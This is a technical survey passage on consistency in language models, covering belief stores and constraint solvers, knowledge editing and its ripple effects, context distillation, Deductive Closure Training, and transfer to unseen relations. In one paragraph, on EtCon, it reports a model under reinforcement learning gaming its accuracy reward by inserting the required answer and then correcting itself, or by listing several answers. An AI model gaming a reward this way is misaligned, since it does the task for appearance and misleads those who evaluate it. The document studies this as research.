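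Related beliefs can lead the solver to the correct answer. Suppose the store also holds "a swallow is a songbird" at 0.80, with a rule of weight 1 that songbirds are birds. Even with the second pair of weights, calling the swallow a fish and not a bird now has a penalty of at least 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35, while dropping "fish" still has a penalty of 0.70. The method therefore works when true beliefs have more support from related beliefs than false ones do, much as consistency regularization needs wrong pseudo-labels to have mostly correct neighbours.

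### BeliefBank and its hand-made rules

For BeliefBank's constraints, the researchers picked facts from ConceptNet by hand and turned them into 1,836 implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They added 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories from ConceptNet and WordNet, a database of word meanings, assuming that neighbouring categories never overlap. They also wrote weak rules in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or…". Without these, a solver could satisfy every implication by labelling every statement false.

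Macaw-Large answered the test questions in ten batches, and after each batch the solver ran over all the answers so far. A second method, feedback, added three stored beliefs to the prompt for a new question. The model answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, but "no" when the prompt included the stored belief that a swallow is not a fish. Feedback worked best when it used the beliefs that would clash most strongly with a possible answer.

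The table gives the results after all ten batches. Consistency is the share of rules that the beliefs satisfy, counting only rules whose premise the system accepts.

| Set-up | F1 on facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Feedback | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Solver and feedback | 86.6% | 97.0% |

With the solver alone, F1 rose from 72.3% after the first batch to 85.8% after the last, so a fuller store produced better repairs. The effect of feedback also depended on what was in the store. When the researchers asked every question again, with the model's uncorrected answers to all the others available as context, F1 was only 74.5%.

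The test favoured the solver in two ways. First, annotators labelled only the facts that no rule implied, and the rules supplied the remaining labels, so the solver was enforcing the same rules that had produced most of the answer key. Second, the model's errors were mostly false statements that it accepted as true, and rules about exclusive categories are well suited to removing these. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom.

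When the model accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver correctly dropped "vertebrate", because dropping "plant" would have clashed with "a pine is a tree" and other beliefs. But the solver also overturned the correct belief that a rat is not a cat. The model had accepted that rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules linking such traits to cats together outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat.

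### Letting an inference model find the rules

Hand-made rules cover only the topics that somebody has written rules for. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, build the constraints afresh for each question, from explanations that the model writes:

1. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, receives a statement such as "War cannot have a tie" and writes three explanations of why it is true and three of why it is false.
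2. The model then judges each explanation and its denial. If it accepts one and rejects the other, that branch stops. Otherwise the model explains the explanation in both directions, and the method discards branches that still fail the test.
3. Each surviving endpoint E gets a weight based on the probability of "true" for E and for its denial, (p(E) − p(not E)) / (p(E) + p(not E)). With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the weight is 0.8.
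4. A small inference model, trained to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, checks every pair of statements. Each relation it finds becomes a constraint of weight 1.
5. A MaxSAT solver chooses truth values for the explanations and the original statement together.

On Com2Sense, a set of commonsense statements, this method raised accuracy on the development set to 72.5%, compared with 58.1% for direct answers and 61.4% for a majority vote over 20 explanations. When Jung and colleagues took the relations from GPT-3's own probabilities instead of the inference model, accuracy was 65.6%, so a large part of the gain came from the separate inference model.

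The Com2Sense test set pairs similar statements that have opposite answers. The method got 75.0% of single statements right and both statements in a pair right 68.7% of the time. If its errors within a pair were independent, the second figure would be about 56%. UnifiedQA-3B, which was trained on labelled examples, scored 71.3% on single statements and 51.3% on pairs, almost exactly as independent errors would give. The improvement is notable because the solver handled each statement separately.

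Human judges also rated 50 questions that the method had answered wrongly. In 42% of them, every explanation that the solver accepted was factual. Many of those questions had no clear-cut answer, so true explanations could support either side.

Maieutic Prompting discards its tree after each question, whereas ConCoRD compares answers to different questions. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model whose top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. An inference model flags the two answers as contradictory, and the solver switches the Afghanistan answer to the original model's second choice, Kabul.

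ConCoRD's penalty for giving up a belief rises more steeply with confidence than BeliefBank's. Giving up a belief with probability p adds a penalty of ln(p/(1 − p)), and breaking a relation that the inference model rates at probability r adds −ln(1 − r). The penalty for overturning a belief at 0.99 is therefore 4.6, about 11 times the 0.41 for a belief at 0.60. With BeliefBank's weights, the ratio would be only 1.65. This protects near-certain beliefs in ConCoRD, which helps if near-certainty is a good sign of truth. Mitchell and colleagues use a small labelled set to tune the balance between the base model and the inference model.

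They also found that the solver may reject a belief with many implications if the model gets even a few of those implications wrong, because keeping the belief then incurs a large penalty. To correct for this, they apply half the usual penalty whenever an assignment satisfies an implication without accepting both of its statements. On BeliefBank's questions, this correction raised the F1 of the larger Macaw-3B from 0.886 to 0.931.

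For Macaw-Large, ConCoRD raised F1 on the same questions from 0.831 to 0.914 and consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. The starting F1 is much higher than the 69.3% in the original BeliefBank tests, so scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the inferred relations with BeliefBank's hand-made rules, consistency rose slightly to 0.934, but F1 fell to 0.862. They suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly following a fixed list.

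The method also works on questions about photos, where accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. The solver can only choose among answers that the model proposes. For the first model, picking the right answer whenever it was among the top two would have raised accuracy to 82.4%.

With Macaw-3B, ConCoRD improved 723 answers and made 277 worse. In each of the paper's three experiments, between 28% and 29% of the changes were harmful.

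### When the model writes its own rules

REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality*, takes its beliefs and rules from one model, Entailer, which has 11 billion parameters. For each option in a multiple-choice question, the model writes premises that would imply it, then premises for those premises. It then judges whether each statement is true and whether each rule holds. REFLEX adds the negation of every statement, with a constraint that exactly one of the two should be true. It also adds a constraint that only one option should be right. This produces an average of more than 350 statements per question.

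On a question about what heating ice will do, the model rejected the correct option, that it will leave a puddle. Yet it accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two statements imply the option. The repair with the lowest penalty was to accept the option.

| Test set | Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
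|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy changed by no more than the equivalent of five questions on any set. One plausible reason for the small change in accuracy is that REFLEX works only with one model's existing beliefs, whereas BeliefBank's rules came from people and ConCoRD's from a separate inference model. The comparison isn't controlled, since the tasks and models also differ.

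Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had not generated an important rule. For example, REFLEX answered that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung because it had no rule that one lung is enough. In about another 30%, the model assigned false beliefs too much confidence for the solver to overturn them. It gave high confidence to the claims that river deltas are water reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct answer about deltas to a wrong one. About 10% involved bad rules, such as inferring that spiders trick their prey because spiders are animals and some animals do.

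### Checking answers as they arrive

Later systems apply the same idea to conversations and to agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools and a memory. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) give a model a set of premises and a series of related questions, each asking whether the premises prove a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown. The model translates each answer into formal logic, and a solver checks it against the premises and the earlier answers. If they conflict, the solver identifies a group of them that can't all be true, and the model revises its latest answer first and earlier ones only if necessary.

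The share of question sets with fully compatible answers rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on single questions stayed about the same. The share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so the model did not become more consistent by answering "unknown" more often. But the repair rule preserves early mistakes. Suppose the premises leave open whether Ana had a key, and the model's first answer is that they prove she did. That answer conflicts with nothing, so the solver accepts it, and later answers must fit it.

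*PACMI* (2026) tracks which premises each conclusion in an agent's memory depends on, and retracts the conclusion when a premise fails. The idea dates from the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a store that keeps rival conclusions with their probabilities, so that an early mistake does not reinforce itself. In the second swallow example, such a store would keep "bird" at 0.55 alongside "fish" at 0.70, and later evidence could make "bird" the more probable of the two.

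### Training on the repairs

None of the four original systems fine-tunes its language model on the solver's output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training the whole pipeline by passing gradients through the solver, and Kassner and colleagues suggest feeding REFLEX's repairs back into the model as future work. Salla and colleagues also make their repairs only at inference time.

Training of this kind has gone further with preferences than with facts. A model may prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can satisfy. *ContraSolver* (2024) removes such loops by reversing the preferences in which the model is least confident, then aligns the model with the corrected preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes REPAIR, which cleans up noisy comparisons by fitting an overall ranking and adds the consistent comparisons to instruction-tuning data.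 The nearest equivalent for facts is Deductive Closure Training, covered in the next section, which fine-tunes a model on statements it has judged to be true as a group.

Training on repaired facts risks teaching the model new errors. If a developer had trained on the answers that ConCoRD changed for Macaw-3B, 28% of those pseudo-labels would have made the model worse. A threshold like FixMatch's might help, by keeping only repairs that score much better than the next-best assignment. In the swallow example, the gap in score is 0.35 when the solver is right and 0.15 when it is wrong. A threshold would not catch errors in which the model is highly confident.

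Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, use correct answers instead of a solver to change the beliefs in a model's weights. They prompt the model for the fact that would lead to its wrong answer and the fact that would lead to the right one, then train it to make the first less likely and the second more likely. This raised OLMo-7B's accuracy on unseen questions by up to 9.6 points. Training on the answers themselves in the same way corrected 92.6% of the questions that OLMo had missed in one training set, but lowered its accuracy on unseen questions from 42.9% to 39.6%.

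### Repairing answers or changing the model

Repairing answers adds computation to every question, mostly in model calls rather than in the solver. ConCoRD's solver took less than 20 milliseconds per question on average. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) also reports solver times of milliseconds, and most of the time goes to the model call that translates a problem into logic. REFLEX writes and judges hundreds of statements for one question. ConCoRD compares every pair of candidate answers to different questions, so ten questions with two candidates each produce 180 pairs, or 360 if the inference model reads each pair in both orders. A model trained on the constraints answers in a single call.

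A store is much easier to inspect. Someone can see which belief the solver overturned and which rule prompted the change, and can correct the record. In a small BeliefBank test, a person corrected the bad beliefs after the first batch, six on average. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of those corrections. This advantage depends on good record-keeping. *TOKI* (2026) warns of agent memories that lose the overwritten fact, and of language-model judges that resolve the same contradiction differently on repeated attempts. The record also explains only the combined system's answer, and Kassner and colleagues make no claim about how the model inside REFLEX reasons.

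The solver can correct an answer only if the system has related beliefs and constraints. Otherwise, the system returns the model's raw answer. Training can also help with things missing from the training data, as Calanzone and colleagues found, but it can make the model worse in other ways, as their implication-only training did with negation. A solver doesn't change the model, so a bad repair affects other answers only if the system feeds it back into later prompts.

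Belief stores and consistency training both need a source of accurate constraints. A false rule, such as "all birds fly", causes errors whether it is used in a solver or a training loss. With a store, the developer can delete the rule and run the solver again on the model's original answers. After training, the rule's effects are spread through the weights, so the developer has to retrain from an earlier copy of the model or try to train the error out.

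## Carrying a new fact through to related questions

A belief store corrects answers after the model gives them. When something in the world changes, a developer may want to change the model itself. The new fact should then change the model's answers to related questions, which is called propagation. Every answer that the new fact entails or contradicts should change, and every other answer should stay the same.

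A standard example comes from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023). A model trained on text from 2021 gives Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister, and a developer in 2023 wants it to give Rishi Sunak.

| Question | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK's prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is the prime minister's spouse? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
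| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Conservative | Conservative |
| Which country does Rishi Sunak lead? | None | The UK |
| Who is Boris Johnson's spouse? | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson |
| What is the capital of the UK? | London | London |

The party question is a poor test because its answer is the same whether or not the change has propagated. The last two questions test whether the change has altered facts that should stay the same.

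Pres and colleagues treat propagation as a case of equivariance: when a new fact changes the model's picture of the world, its answers should change to match. But consistency alone doesn't determine which answer should change. If a model answers that Sunak is prime minister and that the prime minister is married to Carrie Johnson, it could remove the conflict by going back to answering that Boris Johnson is prime minister. The new fact therefore has to stay fixed while the related answers change.

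### Which old belief should give way

Even when the new fact is held fixed, several answers to related questions can be consistent with it. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask what a model should conclude on learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The two men could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. The same problem arises with denials, since learning that the UK's prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't give the model the new address.

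Philosophers call this problem belief revision. Under a classical theory from 1985, one should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and information, but there is no accepted standard for identifying them. A constraint solver would drop the belief with the lowest weight, but other policies are possible.

Many consequences of a new fact are only probable. Suppose that after an edit, the evidence makes it 95% likely that Ana studied at a school of architecture. If 60% of the school's former students become architects, compared with 2% of other people, the probability that she is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 57%.

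Hase and colleagues built a test around calculations like this one. They trained a small model (83 million parameters) from scratch on statements about 100,000 facts, in which one property, such as a person's place of education, made others more likely. A Bayesian model fitted to the same text supplied the correct probabilities after each edit. After fine-tuning on a new fact, the language model gave that fact every time, but its accuracy on related questions whose answers should have changed fell from 97% to 1%. Even before the edits, the model hadn't learned what words such as "not" mean, so a larger model might do better.

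### Direct edits to the weights

The best-known early editing methods insert facts by changing a model's weights. ROME rewrites part of a single layer to insert one fact, and MEMIT spreads the change over several layers to insert many. MEND trains a second network to turn the ordinary fine-tuning update into a more targeted one.

Zhong and colleagues tested these methods with questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. For example, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model then has to work out which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is based in. The table gives results for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that could recall every original fact in the chains.

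| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions correct | Chain questions correct, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original answers | | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

GPT-J was already poor at combining facts before the edits, and the edits made it much worse. MEMIT inserted nearly every fact, but the model could rarely use them in a chain of reasoning.

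*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that covers more kinds of consequence. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the brother should now have Prince as a sibling, and an answer about the professions of Prince's siblings should include the brother's. The model should also include the brother when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, or when a question about Prince's siblings uses his full name. Tyka should still be his sister, and his mother should stay the same.

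The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on these tests, depending on the model and the set of facts, counting only successful edits and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA 7B. When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave its old answer only 20.5% of the time. It declined to answer 45% of the time and produced something wrong or unrelated 34.5% of the time, so the edit had disturbed related knowledge without updating it.

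Newer editors still do worse than putting the new facts in the prompt. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods on the same RippleEdits subjects. On Qwen2.5-7B, a system that retrieved the new facts and put them in the prompt scored 43.8%, compared with 16.8% for AlphaEdit, 14.5% for ROME and 14.2% for WISE. These numbers aren't comparable with Cohen and colleagues' because the scoring differs. *MetaKE* (2026), which takes later uses of a fact into account when it edits, beats AlphaEdit on five of the six RippleEdits criteria and ties on the other, though only with one edit at a time.

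Another approach is to edit the consequences directly. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes ChainEdit, which uses logical rules to derive the other facts that should change and edits them together with the original fact. ChainEdit doesn't explicitly protect the neighbouring facts that should stay the same.

Retrieved facts placed in the prompt can also interfere with answers to unrelated questions, as *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) notes, although the interference lasts only while the facts are in the prompt.

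*DeepEdit* (2024) found that the answer key was wrong for 998 of the 3,000 questions in the usual MQuAKE subset if a system held all the edits at once, because an edit meant for one question changed the answer to another. Zhong and colleagues fixed the subset in September 2024. The GPT-J results above don't have this problem, because the researchers applied each question's edits separately.

### Answering as if the fact were in the prompt

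Since models handle a fact better in the prompt than in the weights, a developer can train them to reproduce their prompted behaviour without the prompt. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, use this approach, called context distillation, to teach models about new things such as a television series:

1. Take a sentence that defines the new thing, and have a language model write five short continuations.
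2. Show a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, the definition followed by a continuation, and record its probabilities for each token.
3. Show the model in training, the student, only the continuation, and pull its probabilities towards the teacher's.

For a definition d and a continuation c, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|c|-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{|c|} D_{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid d, c_{<j}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_{<j})\bigr)$$

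Here θ₀ is the original model, c_{<j} is the part of the continuation before token j, and ℓ is the position where the new thing's name ends. The sum leaves out the tokens up to ℓ because the student's input doesn't yet show what the text is about.

Context distillation trains a model to answer a prompt without some added text as if the text were there. Bias-augmented consistency training does the reverse, training the model to answer with the text as if it weren't there. Both methods train the model to give the same answer with and without the text, and the choice of target determines whether it learns to absorb the text or ignore it.

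The loss acts only on tokens whose probability the definition changes. For example, learning that ChatGPT is a chatbot raises the probability of "respond" after "ChatGPT can". Ordinary fine-tuning on the same continuation would also train the model to repeat details that the writer made up.

The answers to the test questions were easy to infer from the definitions. For example, after learning that *Dracula* is a horror series, a model had to choose the best ending for "Dracula makes me…". The first figure in each cell is accuracy on questions about the new thing. The second is accuracy on similar questions about other things, and it should not change.

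| Method | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.1 / 34.1 | 32.9 / 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 / 18.3 | 62.9 / 24.1 |
| Fine-tuning on definition and GPT-3.5's continuations | 66.5 / 28.8 | 59.4 / 33.8 |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 61.8 / 32.6 | 58.2 / 31.4 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9 / 32.5 | 65.3 / 28.7 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 / 34.1 | 64.1 / 32.9 |

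On GPT-Neo, distillation nearly matched the best fine-tuning and did less damage to other answers. On GPT2-XL, distillation from GPT-3.5's continuations scored higher on the new things but did more damage than fine-tuning on the same continuations. On both models, it also slightly outscored the prompt it was meant to imitate. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 added information that wasn't in the definition, which may explain some of the gain.

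A more recent form of self-distillation also teaches the model why a fact changed. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 scored 85.3% on chain questions from the part of MQuAKE that covers real changes, such as new heads of government. That part of the test is now outdated. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 60.8% of its two-step questions correctly before any edit, probably because its training data included the "new" facts.

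### Training on the consequences

Instead of hoping that a model will infer the consequences of a fact, a developer can have it write them out and then train on them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) do this in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. The deductive closure of a set of statements is the set together with everything that follows from it. Their method has five steps:

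1. Start with seed documents, which can be trusted statements, new facts or claims that the model wrote itself.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Prompt the model for the probability that each statement is true, including the seed.
4. Choose the most probable set of true and false labels in which a true seed makes its implications true and its contradictions false.
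5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking tasks, also train it to call the others false.

If r_j is a statement and t_j its label, step 4 selects

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T)\prod_j p_\theta(t_j \mid r_j)$$

where c(T) is 1 for a consistent set of labels and 0 for any other.

Suppose the model writes the seed "Cusco is the capital of Peru" and gives it a 60% probability of being true. It gives 20% to the implication "Peru's government sits in Cusco" and 90% to the contradiction "Lima is the capital of Peru". Labelling each statement separately would make them true, false and true, which is inconsistent. The most probable consistent set labels only the Lima statement true, with probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. Keeping the seed would require the labels true, true and false, with probability 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012, so the method rejects the seed.

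When the seed is a new fact, its label is fixed as true, so the model can't avoid an implication by rejecting the fact. For edits, Akyürek and colleagues train only on the new facts and their implications. Step 4 then involves no choice, because everything a true seed implies is also true, and any gain must come from the extra text.

They tested this on MQuAKE with Llama-2-7B, using two versions of the prompt. They either prompted directly for implications, or prompted first for related facts and then for implications that combine those facts with the edit. The table shows accuracy on chain questions as the number of edits grows. MeLLo, proposed by Zhong and colleagues, leaves the weights unchanged and looks up edits in an external memory.

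| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuning on continuations | 4.4% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Implications using related facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Both kinds of implication | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Akyürek and colleagues report supervised gains of 3 to 26 points across their benchmarks. The 26-point gain appears to be the lead over MeLLo at 10 edits, where each run had only about 30 test questions. At 1,000 edits, the best version led by 4 points. The prompt may also have helped, because one of its sample implications is about "the head of the country where Stephen Hawking was born", which is similar in form to the test questions.

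In a manual check, only 30% of the generated plain implications and 36% of those using related facts followed logically from the edit, although most of the rest were plausible. For example, one edit linked the basketball player Chauncey Billups to pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, and the model inferred that he was born there, though somebody can play a Finnish sport without being born in Finland. As in the Obama and Trudeau example, the model had picked one of several possible worlds, and training on the inference would make that choice permanent.

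The method also helps with the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that require "B is A". After ordinary fine-tuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", Llama-2-7B named the child of a given parent 2.2% of the time. Training on implications raised this to 48.3%, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On two sets of descriptions of people, accuracy in the reverse direction rose less, from about 3% to 11% on one set and 16% on the other.

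Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, got larger gains on reversals without selecting a consistent set. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on facts it couldn't already know. After ordinary fine-tuning on descriptions of fictional celebrities, the model had near-zero accuracy on reversals because it kept choosing names it had seen as answers in training. With the whole dataset in the prompt instead, its accuracy was close to perfect.

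They then had a model rewrite and reverse single sentences, and draw inferences that linked one document to the rest of the dataset. Fine-tuning on the original data plus this new text also brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to perfect. Since the prompt included examples of reversals, the new text probably contained many of the statements being tested.

A second dataset copied the structure of real categories, such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", but replaced the words with invented ones. Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts gave the model other ways to reach the answer. Adding inferences helped further and often beat putting the dataset in the prompt. But when the training text gave only a category's parent, such as "dogs are mammals", and no other facts about the category, the deductions stayed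 hard for every method.

### What the consistency check adds

The clearest test of the check uses the version of Deductive Closure Training that starts from the model's own claims. Akyürek and colleagues tested this version on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. The ± figures show the variation across three runs.

| Training data | Generated statements | Accuracy |
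|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | | 71.7% |
| The model's own seed claims | 93 | 80.0% ± 4.6 |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 586 | 83.5% ± 3.0 |
| The same, without the consistency check | 586 | 77.5% ± 2.8 |
| 20 labelled claims, ordinary fine-tuning | | 77.2% ± 5.4 |
| 20 labelled claims, Deductive Closure Training | 40 | 80.6% ± 3.1 |

About 8 of the 12 points gained without supervision came from training on the seed claims alone, which involves no logical inference. The full method gained another 3.5 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. Adding implications and contradictions without the check gave lower accuracy than the seeds alone, and adding the check raised accuracy by 6 points. This suggests the check matters when the generated text contains errors, but three runs are weak evidence.

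Given 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, the untrained model called both true 34.4% of the time. Training on seed claims alone reduced this to 20.4%, and the full method reduced it to 19.2%, so even the gain in coherence came mostly from practice at judging claims.

*EtCon* (2025) gives a different reason to reward consistency. The method first edits a fact into the model's weights, then uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason with it. In one reply, after training without the consistency part of the reward, the model worked through the problem, inserted the required answer to earn the accuracy reward, and immediately corrected itself. In another, after training without a penalty for extra text, it listed several answers. These two examples show a loophole in the accuracy reward, but not how often models used it.

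The only outside information the unsupervised version uses is a few labelled examples in the prompt that asks whether a claim is true. Otherwise, it relies on the model's existing knowledge. Akyürek and colleagues prove that training improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The related seed answers must be right with probability at least p*, and seeing a correct one must multiply the model's chance of answering the question correctly by at least 1/p* on average. If p* is 80% and the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, a correct related answer must raise this to at least 50% on average. If the model is already right 85% of the time, the second condition would require 106%, so the proof can't apply. The proof also covers only a simplified version of the method without the consistency check, so it doesn't show what the check contributes.

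The check also uses the model's own probabilities, so it has the same weakness as projection. If the model gives high probabilities to Cusco and to the statements that fit it, the most probable consistent labels still mark Cusco as correct, and fine-tuning strengthens the error.

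## Transfer to unseen relations, domains and question types

A developer can train on only a small share of the questions users will ask, so consistency training is useful mainly if it also changes the answers to other questions. Deductive Closure Training gets some of this effect by writing out the consequences of each fact. Most other methods rely on the model to generalise, and how well it does so depends on how different the test questions are from the training questions.

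### Five levels of transfer

The table lists five levels of transfer, from nearest to furthest. The last column gives a typical example of leakage at each level, meaning something from training that makes the test easier than it looks.

| Level | Training covers | Test covers | What can fake success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Three wordings of "What is the capital of Peru?" | A fourth wording | The same program wrote both sets of wordings |
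| New entity | The capital of Peru | The capital of Chile | The model has learned which answer is most common |
| Held-out relation | Capitals | Currencies | The two relations share answers, or one implies the other |
| New domain or format | Short factual questions | Long medical explanations | The model has learned a uniform style of answer |
| New kind of consistency | Paraphrases | Negations | Some training paraphrases contained negations |

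"Born in" and "died in" are separate relations that both have cities as answers, so training on one can change the model's answers to the other. Paraphrase data can accidentally include negation, because "Is it false that Lima isn't the capital of Peru?" is a correct, if clumsy, paraphrase of "Is Lima the capital of Peru?"

Sadanandan and Behzadan's model that always answers "Yes" would pass the consistency tests at every level except negation, so a consistency score on new questions means little without the accuracy on those questions.

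### New wordings and new cues

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models without labels to give the same answer across different prompt formats, then tested them on five held-out formats. The experiments used ANLI, three sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 15 formats for each set. Agreement on the held-out formats generally rose with the number of training formats. However, some runs trained on all 15 formats, which must include the test formats. On the third ANLI set, results dipped slightly between five and ten training formats and improved only at 15, so that improvement isn't evidence of transfer.

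Some kinds of rewording are harder to generalise to than others. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) describes representations of a language model's internal states that should respond to changes in meaning but not in wording. When the researchers left question forms and passive sentences out of training, the representations usually ignored them at least as well as the rewordings used in training. When they left out simplified and verbose versions, the representations were 60% to 69% as selective. The experiment didn't retrain the language model, so it is only indirect evidence about consistency training.

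Training against one type of cue also transfers only partly to others. Gupta and colleagues trained models to ignore suggested answers, then tested them on five other types of cue, including a planted earlier answer and misleading worked examples. The training worked less well on these than on the trained cue, and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) barely changed how often Llama 3.1 8B followed them.

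Rate matching transferred best. It uses reinforcement learning to make a model give the cued answer about as often with the cue as without it. But after this training, Gemma 2 2B answered D to 54% of the questions that had no cue. A model that favours D is harder to push towards A, B or C, whatever it has learned about cues. When the researchers compared against the original Gemma with its answers adjusted to favour D to a similar degree, rate matching did only about as well as BCT. On Llama, rate matching still did clearly better than BCT.

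### Three relations in training, 25 in the test

Elazar and colleagues ran the first test on held-out relations in 2021, using BERT, which predicts hidden words in a sentence. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 expert-checked sentence patterns for 38 relations. The patterns linking a television show to its original network include "X originally aired on Y" and "X premiered on Y". The researchers fill in X, hide Y, and have BERT choose Y from the correct answers for every X in that relation.

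Consistency is the share of pattern pairs for which BERT makes the same choice. Suppose a relation has nine patterns, and BERT chooses NBC for *Seinfeld* in eight of them and ABC in the ninth. Then 28 of the 36 pairs match, so consistency is 78%. Accuracy uses one standard pattern per relation.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_{n<m}\left[D_{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n)\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$$

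Q_n is BERT's distribution over the candidate answers when the fact appears in pattern n. The sum covers every pair of patterns for the relation. Because the loss compares only the candidates, it does not constrain most of BERT's vocabulary. The anchor, L_MLM, is BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words, applied to the patterns of the training relations.

Elazar and colleagues trained on only three relations: the original language of a work, what something is named after, and the network that first showed a programme. They picked these at random after excluding relations about places, which are very common in the data and could have caused leakage. They used three more relations to choose settings such as λ, and tested on the remaining 25. They did not exclude relations about languages, so any test relation with languages as answers would share candidate answers with a training relation.

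The table gives averages over the 25 test relations. The last column is the share of facts the model gets right in every pattern.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 24.4% | 100.0% | 24.4% |
| BERT before training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Full training | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Without the consistency loss | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
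| Consistency loss over the whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| Without the hidden-word loss | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Consistency on the unseen relations rose by 5.8 points and accuracy by 1.8, both statistically significant. Nearly half of the consistency gain came from more of BERT's ordinary training on similar sentences, and the consistency loss itself added about 3 points. That is a modest effect, though three relations are very little training data.

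The last row shows that a degenerate solution can also transfer. Without its anchor, the model was far more consistent on relations it had not trained on, but less accurate than if it had always given the most common answer.

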